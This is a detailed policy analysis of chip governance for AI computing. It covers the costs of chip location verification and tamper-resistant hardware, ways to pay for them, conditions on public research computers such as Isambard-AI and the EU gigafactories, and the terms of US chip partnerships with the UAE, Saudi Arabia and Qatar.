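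Even a small slowdown would be expensive. If a developer's 100,000 chips ran 5% slower, it would lose the equivalent of 5,000 chips. At $25,000 each, that is $125 million, or $1,250 for every chip in the cluster, a hundred times the annual cost of location checks in the earlier example. A subsidy for verifying training runs might have to cover a loss of this size, and a developer racing its competitors might not accept money in exchange for lost time.

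### Tamper-resistant hardware

CNAS estimates that tamper-evident or tamper-proof chips would take 18 months to four years to develop. As a rough conversion to dollars, a designer that put 100 engineers on the job at $500,000 a year each would spend $75 million to $200 million over that time, or $75 to $200 a chip across a million chips. Each chip would also need extra parts, such as sensors or a sealed enclosure, and a sealed machine is harder to repair.

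Delay could cost the designer far more than the engineering work. A company that sells a million chips a year at $25,000 each takes in about $2 billion a month, so delaying a new processor by one month could cost more than the whole engineering programme. A government could reduce this risk by applying the requirement only to chips whose design has not begun.

Cheaper research might remove part of the need for new silicon. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a secret key, which an attacker might extract. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A reliable fingerprint would make it harder for another machine to impersonate a smuggled chip, but preventing an owner from disabling an operating licence would still require tamper-resistant hardware.

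### Is the industry right that it may be infeasible?

Representative Foster says Nvidia told him privately that it could implement chip tracking, which seems to contradict the Semiconductor Industry Association's "potentially infeasible" objection of March 2026. MIT Technology Review published his account on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The account relies on Foster's memory of private conversations, because he said Nvidia's staff "never put anything in writing", and he has an interest in the matter as a sponsor of the Chip Security Act.

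But other evidence supports Foster. In May 2025, independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with him that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. That month, AI Frontiers reported that Nvidia had acknowledged that a system to send "limited telemetry", including location, was technically feasible. By December, Nvidia had built software that could show customers which country their chips were in, according to APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips*.

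The association still has a point, because Nvidia designed its software for customers who want to look after their own machines, and a smuggler would try to defeat it. No one has run location checks on a million chips in dozens of countries against owners who may try to defeat them. The association also represents companies other than Nvidia, and their chips may lack a suitable key. In July 2025, it and other trade groups asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before any mandate. Public money could pay for that review, and a trial on 10,000 exported chips would probably cost a few million dollars.

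Nvidia has also stopped denying that AI chips are being smuggled. In 2025 its co-founder, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026 he told two congressional committees that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a hostile summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans.

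### Would the features make chips less secure?

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document for the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" all of these. That overstates the protection, because the June text neither requires nor forbids a kill switch. Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip could not connect until someone had verified the licence.

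Critics often cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in that access mechanism. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

The comparison is unconvincing for location verification, because a landmark server receives only a signed number and a time, not the owner's data. The checks add some risk, since they require an outside connection that a cautious operator would prefer to block. The comparison is much better for operating licences, because an attacker who took over the licensing system could shut down large numbers of chips at once, perhaps including some in hospitals or power grids. Spending on security testing could make such an attack less likely, but it could not reassure a foreign buyer who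 fears that the US government will use the system as intended.

### Lost sales

According to Transformer, Nvidia treats location tracking and backdoors as the same problem because either could make foreign customers distrust its chips and buy fewer of them. The concern has some basis, since Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after the Chip Security Act appeared. Other governments may also dislike hardware that reports to servers the United States trusts.

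Sales lost to buyers' distrust could easily cost more than everything else combined. The whole network costs $12.5 million, which equals the revenue from 500 chips. A designer that lost 1% of a million sales would lose $250 million in revenue, twenty times the cost of the network. There is no good estimate of how many sales a designer would lose. Buyers' alternatives are limited for now, because Huawei remains well behind American designers in quality and volume.

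The loss also depends on whether competitors have the same feature. If Nvidia adopted an operating licence and AMD did not, a wary customer could switch to AMD. If a rule covered both, the customer would have to choose a weaker chip or do without. A voluntary subsidy must therefore compensate each designer for sales that might go to an American rival, while a rule for everyone avoids most of those losses.

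Some of the lost sales would also have been to smugglers. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with other evidence of smuggling but does not prove it. A subsidy that covered all of a chip designer's lost revenue would include compensation for sales that export controls were meant to prevent.

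### Ways to pay

For location checks in firmware, the useful public spending would be on shared landmark servers, security testing and investigators. Governments would have more to subsidise with tamper-resistant chips, and could pay for them in several ways.

| Method | When the government pays | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Before or during the work | Enclosures and designs that any company could use | Designers may ignore the result |
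| Prize | When someone passes a test or finds a flaw | Security testing | Smugglers may pay more for the same flaw |
| Credit per chip | At each sale | Extra parts in every chip | It also rewards chips that would have had the feature anyway |
| Advance market commitment | When a product meets the specification | New designs from small companies | The order may be too small to interest Nvidia |

CNAS recommended a mix of grants and prizes. It thought designers would have to do most of the development themselves, but university and commercial laboratories could work on tamper-proof enclosures. It also proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips.

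Such a prize would be cheap and would produce evidence quickly. But smugglers have moved as many as 10,000 GPUs in one shipment, which would be worth about $250 million at H100 prices, so someone who found a way to fake those chips' locations could probably sell it for more than a $1 million prize. The prize would still attract honest researchers, provided the designer had to fix what they found.

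A credit per chip is a poor way to pay for firmware. A $100 credit on a million chips would cost $100 million a year, eight times as much as the server network, and would cut the price of each chip by only 0.4%. It would also cover the more than 100,000 GPUs that already run Nvidia's monitoring software. A credit makes more sense for a tamper-proof chip that costs, say, $200 more to make. The government could end the credit once the feature became standard.

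### Promising a market

An advance market commitment puts the development risk on the company, because the government pays nothing until a product meets the specification. The best-known example is the 2009 commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. Donors pledged $1.5 billion to raise the price of early doses, and manufacturers agreed to sell later doses to poor countries at a capped price. Two companies already had suitable vaccines close to market, so the money probably did more to expand production than to prompt new research. A commitment for location verification would have the same limitation, because the technology largely exists, but one for tamper-proof AI chips could lead to more new development.

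Britain has applied the idea to AI hardware. In November 2025 the government promised to buy up to £100 million of AI chips from British start-ups once the chips met a performance standard. Start-ups that had not finished their designs could fairly easily meet a standard that also required attestation or tamper resistance. But £100 million would buy only about 5,000 chips at H100 prices, which is too few to influence Nvidia.

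Access to foreign markets is worth much more to a large designer. CNAS's proposal, described earlier, would reward designers with looser export rules instead of cash. Burga proposed a version that would tighten the rules for ordinary chips. At the time, a company in a partly restricted country could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga suggested cutting this limit to 200 in places where smuggling seemed likely, such as Malaysia and Singapore, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips that passed a security certification.

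The difference of 1,500 chips is worth $37.5 million a year for each customer that buys up to the limit. One customer would bring in three times the annual cost of the server network, and a few could pay for engineering tamper-proof hardware. This is a far stronger incentive than a typical research grant, and it costs the government almost nothing. Burga's version is also safer than loosening the rules, because controls would be no weaker than before if the features failed.

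Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when the Commerce Department exempted data from certain export rules if the sender encrypted it to a high standard. The large American cloud companies now meet that standard and advertise that they do. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, since customers want encryption for their own protection, but few would choose a chip because the US government could check where it was.

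The main problem with export promises is that governments change them. The import limit in Burga's proposal came from a January 2025 rule, which Commerce said in May 2025 it would withdraw. This risk matters little for location checks, because a designer can add location firmware within months and benefit quickly. A tamper-proof chip could take four years, so the designer would be relying on the next administration to honour the promise.

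Cash has an advantage because a company can enforce a signed contract more easily than a statement about future export policy. Congress could back such a statement with cash by authorising Commerce to reimburse a designer's engineering costs if it built the agreed features and the government then closed the market. On the rough figures above, that guarantee would cost at most about $200 million per designer, and nothing if the government kept the market open.

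## What could public research computing require?

Governments also pay for AI computing and offer it free or cheaply to researchers, start-ups and public bodies. As the customer, a government could insist on governed chips without changing a tax law or an export rule. This requirement would cover few of the chips that matter for smuggling or frontier training, because public programmes hold a small and shrinking share of the world's AI computing. A better reason to start with public machines is that researchers could test governance features on them and publish the results.

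### Four programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) matches researchers with computing time, data and models from federal agencies and private partners. The partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI (GovExec, 2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 and is now making it permanent. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. NAIRR's new operations centre has $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026). The centre will manage cybersecurity standards but will not buy machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so NAIRR has none of its own to count.

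Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two supercomputers. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol has 5,444 Nvidia GPUs from the same generation as the H100, and Dawn at Cambridge has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Academics, public researchers and small and medium-sized companies can apply for time. The University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn* requires projects to take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The government has promised £1 billion to expand the country's public computing capacity twenty-fold by about 2030.

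The European programme is larger. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its member states, supports 19 "AI factories", supercomputers with support services for researchers, start-ups and small companies. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has the computing power of about 24,000 H100s. In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories", which private consortia would build and run. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), four medium-sized sites would each start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100s and grow to 75,000, while three large sites would each start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000.

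The EU would support each gigafactory by buying computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of its computing equipment, and member states would match that amount. EuroHPC has not chosen any consortium yet. Bids for the large sites close on 30 December 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). Bids for the medium-sized sites close in February.

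India subsidises time on chips that private companies own. Users pay about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour for each GPU. *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*, from siliconindia, reports that the government had approved 14 providers with 34,381 GPUs. In March 2026, a minister told parliament that the total was 38,231. Of the 190 projects approved by then, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and small firms, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). IndiaAI's public register, *Number of Our Users*, lists each applicant with the number and type of GPUs, the provider and the subsidy.

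A government can attach a condition when it funds a machine, in its contract with the operator, or in the terms that users accept.

### Funding the machine

Of these points, only the purchase gives a government influence over what the chips contain. A funder might require every AI processor to support attestation and location verification. Nvidia's H100 already comes close to meeting this requirement, so for a machine bought today it would mainly exclude chips that lack these functions.

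Funders' existing conditions concern suppliers and security more than chip functions, though China has gone further and told state-funded data centres whose chips to use. The British funder's terms for Isambard-AI, in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, require purchases to comply with the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers review some deals on security grounds. EuroHPC scores gigafactory bids on supply-chain security, but this earns at most 8 of the 100 technical points. The technical score makes up 40% of the overall quality score, so supply-chain security contributes at most 3.2 points out of 100. If a governance feature earned only a fraction of those points, a bidder could leave it out with little effect on its score. A minimum requirement would be stronger, because EuroHPC rejects bids that fail one.

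EuroHPC could also use its size as a buyer to seek governance features. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) allows it to set up framework contracts for advanced AI processors, from which the consortia could buy. At their minimum sizes, the seven gigafactories would start with the equivalent of 220,000 H100s and grow to 600,000. At $25,000 each, the full order would be worth $15 billion, though newer chips would supply the same computing power for less. Nvidia would take an order of that size seriously, and it is far larger than Britain's £100 million promise to chip start-ups. The European Commission has already signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the bidders, according to Quartz (2026), so it could raise governance features with the companies that would have to build them.

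The timetable suits firmware better than new silicon. A gigafactory must start operating within 18 months of signing its contract, and CNAS thought a designer would need at least about that long to develop tamper-evident chips. The expansion is a better opportunity, because EU money for it will arrive in 2028 at the earliest. However, the published tender contains no such requirement, and procurement law limits how much a public buyer can change a contract after awarding it. EuroHPC would probably have to put the condition into the later contracts for computing time, or into a framework contract for chips.

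### The operator's contract

A contract with the operator can keep the features in use after the machine arrives. For example, it could require the operator to leave attestation on except during recorded maintenance and to have each chip answer a location challenge once a week. The operator would keep a signed log of the replies for auditors.

EuroHPC has its own reason to want such a log. It will not start paying for a gigafactory's computing time until the site passes a technical audit, and where a project has sites of different sizes in several countries, it divides the EU money by the number of chips at each. Signed replies would let auditors check cheaply that 25,000 chips exist and are at the site claiming for them. The operator must also submit a yearly audit report on how the EU's computing time was used, which could include the location log.

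The EU's sovereignty rules complicate this. EuroHPC JU requires a gigafactory to store and process its core operational data, including telemetry, only inside the EU. Location replies are telemetry, so sending them to an American server would probably break the rule. Nvidia's new requirement that foreign neoclouds run Fleet Intelligence could cause the same problem if the software sends data to the United States. An operating licence that an American company had to renew would be even harder to accept, because under the tender the infrastructure should also be immune from foreign interference.

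A European body could avoid most of these problems by running the landmark servers itself. It could keep the raw measurements in Europe and send American export officials only a signed statement that all the chips had replied. Bidders have some reason to want an arrangement like this, since EuroHPC also scores them on export-control compliance.

In Britain, the funder could add the condition to its grant to Bristol. In India, the government could write it into the terms for approved providers. Those providers are commercial cloud companies outside the United States, so they resemble the buyers who matter for export enforcement more closely than a British university does. But Nvidia's software requirement may already cover some of them, in which case the Indian condition would add little. NAIRR is the least able to impose the condition because many of its resources come from companies that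 take part voluntarily. Its operations centre could include attestation in its cybersecurity standards, but a partner that objected could withdraw its contribution.

### The user's terms

Users of public computers already accept a good deal of oversight. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI forbid commercial use and allow users to send and receive data only from approved locations. Users must help the university report on their work to its funder and the government. The university can also halt any program if necessary to protect the machine or other users' work. A public operator with that power has little need for an operating licence built into the chip.

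Adding a condition would be easy, because Bristol can change the terms by posting a new version on its website, and anyone who keeps using the machine accepts the change. The university could, for instance, require a short report on any project that uses more than 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The report would give the project's purpose, the largest number of chips it used at once and its total computation.

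India already has a threshold that could trigger such reports, but using it would require reports on many small projects. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours and sends larger ones to a committee. Seven chips use about 5,000 GPU-hours in a month, which is far too little to train a frontier model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Reaching that figure would take roughly 7 million GPU-hours on H100s that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of their maximum.

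### How much computing do governments control?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, leaving about 20% for governments and universities. Public capacity had been growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and private capacity by 2.7. If both rates continued for another year, the public share would now be about 14%.

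Even that share is probably too high, because it comes from a list of known machines, and governments usually announce their supercomputers while companies often do not. Epoch AI has also estimated who owns the world's AI chips. By that estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Governments shared the rest with neoclouds, Chinese companies and all other owners.

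Computing for researchers is an even smaller part. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker 2025) gives 25,000 H100-equivalents as the upper limit for each European AI factory. If all 19 were that large, and every Indian GPU were as powerful as an H100, the European, British and Indian programmes would together have about 520,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2.6% of the 20.2 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025 (*Largest AI Data Center*). The real share must be lower, since even JUPITER falls short of the limit.

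The gap between individual machines is wider. As of November 2026, the largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, nearly seven times the minimum for a finished large gigafactory. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at one site, which stood at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, has doubled every seven months. That trend implies about 1.3 million H100-equivalents today, more than fifty times JUPITER's capacity.

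| Machine or site | H100-equivalents (approximate) | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 | 53 days |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 12 days |
| El Capitan, United States (nuclear weapons research) | 44,000 | 7 days |
| Large EU gigafactory, planned minimum | 100,000 | 3 days |
| Largest private site, from Epoch AI's trend | 1.3 million | 5 hours |

These training times assume that a single run uses every chip at the rate given above, which would rarely happen on a shared public machine. Still, the larger public machines could train a model that the AI Act treats as risky, so they are not too small to matter.

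The location of AI computing further weakens governments' position. The United States hosts about three-quarters of AI supercomputing capacity, while Britain and Germany now play marginal roles, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The European and British programmes, which have the firmest contracts, operate where there is little of this capacity, while NAIRR is in the United States but does not own the machines.

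Public funding for Europe's gigafactories could bring more computing under governance conditions than these shares suggest. The EU and its member states would together pay for at most about a third of the computing equipment, but the duty to screen users covers the whole site, including capacity that a large cloud company rents and resells. If EuroHPC treated attestation or reports of large jobs as part of that screening, each public euro would bring about three euros' worth of equipment under the condition.

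### Public machines as a test bed

A trial can be useful even if the feature covers only a small share of the world's computing. Even buyers who would have accepted the feature anyway are good partners for a trial.

Bristol could run a trial on Isambard-AI in which landmark servers in London, Dublin and Paris time replies from all 5,444 chips for a month. The chips' location is already known, so any reply too slow to show that a chip is in Britain would be a false alarm. If 0.1% of checks failed this way, weekly checks on a million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms a week. The scheme would stay affordable only if most of these could be resolved without a site visit.

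The university could test metering in a similar way. A supercomputer's scheduling software already records how many chips each job uses and for how long. Engineers could compare those records with the chips' signed totals and look for computation that either had missed. A commercial data centre could do this too, but would have less reason to publish any errors it found.

Bristol could easily measure any slowdown by running the same training job with and without the protected mode that workload attestation needs. Even if the feature slowed the whole machine by 5% for a month, only about 200,000 GPU-hours would be lost. A recent British call offered single projects up to a million GPU-hours, so the trial would use no more computing time than a fairly large research award.

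Tests on Dawn's Intel chips could show whether the methods work on hardware from a designer other than Nvidia. Tests on JUPITER could show how encryption between chips affects a training run on thousands of them, though only for the H100's generation. Testing Nvidia's claims about its newer chips would require a newer machine, perhaps one of the gigafactories. NAIRR also offers "sandbox" projects, or isolated environments for experiments, according to Granted AI. Engineers could try out attestation software there without interrupting other researchers.

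Advocates of starting with public machines assume that operators would be willing. This is plausible, because operators depend on public funders and already accept audits and restrictions on users, but there is little direct evidence. The extensions to the gigafactory tender do not suggest that security conditions put bidders off. The EU first extended the deadline after receiving no bids, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October, but the original deadline was still three weeks away, and bidders for projects this large usually submit late. EuroHPC later gave member states' unfinished budget procedures as the reason for extending the deadline for medium-sized sites.

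A trial would also leave out the hardest part of the problem, because the staff at Bristol have no reason to fake a chip's location. To learn whether a smuggler could fake it, the university would have to give a security team spare servers and pay it to extract the keys. Timing is also easy at Isambard-AI, which has good network connections and major internet hubs nearby. A trial in India would reveal more about conditions in the places where smuggling is a concern.

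### Academics, clouds and open research

Critics can fairly object that academics are not the users of concern, because they do not move chips to China and a million GPU-hours is only about a seventh of the computing needed to reach the AI Act's threshold. This is a strong objection to treating NAIRR or the British programme as a way to control risky training. It applies less to the gigafactories, which will serve commercial customers and may give free computing time to European projects that build open frontier models. India also subsidises companies that train foundation models and, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, pays their whole computing bill.

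Conditions could also push users towards commercial clouds, though this seems unlikely for researchers with free computing time. An award of 200,000 GPU-hours would cost $400,000 to replace at an assumed commercial price of $2 an hour, while a 5% slowdown would cost the project the equivalent of $20,000. Few academics would give up the award to avoid that loss. For a company paying full price at a gigafactory, the same slowdown would amount to a 5% price increase, and the company could easily rent elsewhere. The companies most able to leave would include those with enough money to train large models, so a burdensome condition could drive away the users it was meant to cover.

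Losing customers would also hurt the gigafactories financially. EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. A large one can expect at most about €2 billion from the EU and member states combined, and its consortium has to earn the rest from customers. EuroHPC JU could reduce the risk by requiring location checks, which barely slow a chip, and waiting to require workload attestation until a trial has measured how much it slows chips.

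The effect on open research depends on what the operator records. An operator would learn nothing about an experiment from a log of chip locations, and little from a count of GPU-hours. Both records are less intrusive than Bristol's existing terms, which let the university share details of a project, or even its data, with the funder. Attesting which model or dataset a researcher used would be more intrusive, especially for work involving unpublished ideas or medical records. Paperwork would also burden researchers, especially small groups without administrative staff. A threshold of 100,000 GPU-hours would exempt most of these groups, since reaching it in a month would take about 140 chips running continuously.

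## What do sovereign computing partnerships require?

Britain and the EU can buy American chips for their public machines fairly easily. Many other governments first need a foreign partner's permission, money or technical help. In a sovereign computing partnership, one state or its companies help another state obtain national AI computing capacity. The published terms of the main American partnerships cover who owns the data centres, who may use them and how the recipient protects them, but do not require any particular chip feature.

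### What the supplier can offer

A government usually starts by choosing a national company, such as G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Humain in Saudi Arabia or QAI in Qatar. The company plans a data centre and orders AI chips from Nvidia or another American designer. The exporter then applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS can attach conditions. Once the chips arrive, either the national company or an American cloud company runs the site.

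The supplier's government and companies can contribute more than the licence. What they can do about a broken condition depends on what they contributed.

| Contribution | How it helps the recipient | Remedy if the recipient breaks a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chip approval | It can import the chips | Refuse later shipments or withdraw the approval |
| Loan | It can spread the cost over several years | Stop paying out, or demand early repayment |
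| Guarantee or insurance | A public agency covers the bank or exporter if the recipient does not pay | Refuse new cover, since cancelling existing cover would hurt the bank or exporter |
| Equity | An investor buys part of the national company | Use votes or a board seat |
| Operating help | A foreign company runs or secures the site | Withdraw staff and support |

Microsoft's work in the UAE combined several of these. Microsoft bought a stake in G42, and its president joined G42's board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). Microsoft says it received its first export licences largely because of its work on the "cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions" they contained. Those licences let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* reports that the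 Biden administration supported the partnership and also set up a voluntary programme to approve data-centre operators in advance under strict compliance measures.

The Gulf states have plenty of money, so US approval to buy chips is worth more to them than a loan. They pay for their own chips and have promised to invest in the United States. These deals therefore attach conditions more to permission than to subsidies, and they cost the US Treasury very little.

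### The United Arab Emirates

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, called this a "vague mandate" and urged Commerce to publish the requirements.

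The memo estimates that one gigawatt of computing needs about 500,000 chips, so 35,000 chips would use only about 70 megawatts. The UAE–US campus G42 described when it received the approval is a 5-gigawatt project, so G42 would need many more chips. This gave it a strong reason to satisfy BIS.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) loosened the terms in July 2026 by moving the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members qualify for more exceptions to licensing rules. For advanced AI chips, only approved recipients benefit. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), a guide by the law firm Skadden, lists G42, its subsidiary Core42, and UAE government agencies (but not state-owned companies) as approved recipients. BIS also approved eight American AI companies.

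G42 and Core42 will lose this approval in April 2027 unless they become American companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets this as moving their headquarters to the United States, but says they could reapply instead. This is a much stricter ownership condition than the minority stakes Commerce has taken in American chip companies.

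The closest thing to a governed-chip condition came from G42 itself. In early 2026 the company said it intended to verify the location and physical control of its American chips and to track its clusters' use cryptographically, which would be a form of usage metering. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

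G42 would add these checks to its Regulated Technology Environment, a security regime with access controls, staff screening and activity logs. In a statement in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department described the environment as operational in April but said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the wider monitoring system. No published BIS term requires that monitoring system.

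G42 offered the checks without a subsidy, presumably because it wanted more chips. It seems to be a buyer that already complies, so a grant for location verification would have paid it for something it had volunteered to do.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia has published less about its terms. Humain's approval carried the same unpublished security and reporting requirements as G42's. The US government also required assurances from the Saudi government, according to a document Alper and Nellis described for Reuters in March 2026.

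Qatar's agreement is newer and larger. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out the main terms on 23 November ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the US government now uses instead of "AI"). Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. QAI can receive up to 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The sites must meet requirements for physical security, remote access and customer identity checks.

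| Term | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership or operation | G42 must become American by April 2027 or reapply | None published | American companies operate the sites for up to two-thirds of the chips |
| Staffing | G42 screens staff under its own security regime | None published | None published |
| Inspection | BIS monitors compliance; no published visit schedule | Same as the UAE | Same as the UAE |
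| Reporting | G42 must report; details unpublished | Humain must report; details unpublished | Customer checks; no published reporting duty |
| Investment in the US | Agreed | Agreed | Part of a wider 2025 economic deal |
| Chip feature | None published; G42 plans location checks | None published | None published |

The conditions on remote access and customers cover the gap that location verification leaves, namely Chinese companies that rent computing time abroad.

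The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had applied the same idea more widely a few days before the Qatar announcement. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the exporter knows the centre will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from the five-country requirement if they report to BIS.

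The five-country requirement gives BIS a way to spread location verification without a subsidy. When a Malaysian neocloud applies for a licence, for example, BIS could require its chips to respond to regular location challenges. The condition would then apply to the buyers who matter most for smuggling.

### A draft rule with a software condition

US officials did consider asking for a governance feature. The draft rule that Alper and Nellis described had heavier conditions for larger installations:

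- For fewer than 1,000 chips, the buyer could avoid a licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from linking into a larger cluster.
- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the US government.
- For up to 200,000 chips, US export officials might also visit.
- For 200,000 chips or more, the foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

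The anti-clustering software counts as a governance feature because it limits how the owner can use the chips. But the draft applied it only to the smallest installations. A company training a frontier model needs a large cluster, which the software would have prevented. Metering would suit large buyers better, but the reported conditions for them relied instead on promises, visits and investment.

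The Commerce Department withdrew the draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The software condition was probably not the reason, since the investment demand attracted far more attention.

### How the American AI Exports Program finances a package

Countries without the Gulf's wealth may need help paying for chips. The American AI Exports Program, now called the American SI Exports Program, is supposed to connect them with American suppliers and public lenders. It grew out of President Trump's Executive Order 14320, which aims to promote exports of American AI technology.

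The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer complete packages, from chips and data systems to models, cybersecurity and applications. Companies submitted 78 applications by the summer deadline, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Commerce chose the first 33 groups in November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). A second phase, open to applications from 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering a full package.

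A group that Commerce designates may get diplomatic promotion, priority in licence reviews and a referral to federal lenders, but Commerce does not fund the packages. Each lender decides under its own rules, and designation does not guarantee a loan or an export licence.

The main lender is the Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), which finances purchases of American exports. In May, EXIM launched its ExportAI initiative to support packages that Commerce had designated (EXIM, 2026). The bank has more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*.

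Suppose a cloud company in Kenya wanted $100 million of American AI servers. EXIM could lend it the money directly or guarantee a commercial bank's loan. It could also insure the American exporter against non-payment, or guarantee a loan that helped the exporter fill the order. Applicants can also request equity investment, but another agency, such as the US International Development Finance Corporation, would have to provide it.

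The programme's security terms are general. Each group must describe its privacy and security measures and say which American or comparable cybersecurity standards they meet. Companies controlled by a country of concern cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value is American. The call for proposals covers chip suppliers in detail, but none of these terms requires a chip to verify its location.

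### Could the loans carry a governed-chip condition?

Commerce could add a location verification condition when it chooses packages, because it uses no fixed scoring formula and already considers export controls, end users and cybersecurity. A future call could require every data-centre AI chip in a package to support location verification, and require the group to keep it on after delivery. Most packages could meet this condition with existing Nvidia chips and a firmware update.

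EXIM could put a similar promise in its loan agreements. For instance, it might release the last 10% of a loan only after all the chips had answered a location challenge from the declared site. If the borrower later switched the checks off, EXIM could demand early repayment.

EXIM's charter complicates this, because it generally lets the bank refuse credit for non-financial reasons only if the President finds that refusal would serve the national interest. But EXIM may also have a financial reason to ask for the checks. If the chips are security for the loan, EXIM needs to know that the borrower still has them.

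A condition on a guarantee would need a different design. If EXIM cancelled its guarantee when the borrower switched off the checks, the commercial bank would take the loss for the borrower's action, so banks would charge more or refuse to lend. EXIM could instead require the bank to include the condition in its own loan agreement and report any breach.

A below-market loan could save a borrower enough to cover the cost of location checks on its chips. If the borrower repaid a $1 billion loan evenly over five years, at an interest rate one percentage point below the market, its average balance would be about $500 million and it would save roughly $5 million a year. The loan would buy 40,000 chips at $25,000 each. Location checks would cost $500,000 a year at $12.50 a chip, or $5 million at the higher estimate of $125 a chip for a small network.

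Getting a licence one month sooner could be worth more to a cloud company than five years of cheaper interest. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, 40,000 fully used chips would bring in about $58 million a month, although a later licence would only delay some of that income.

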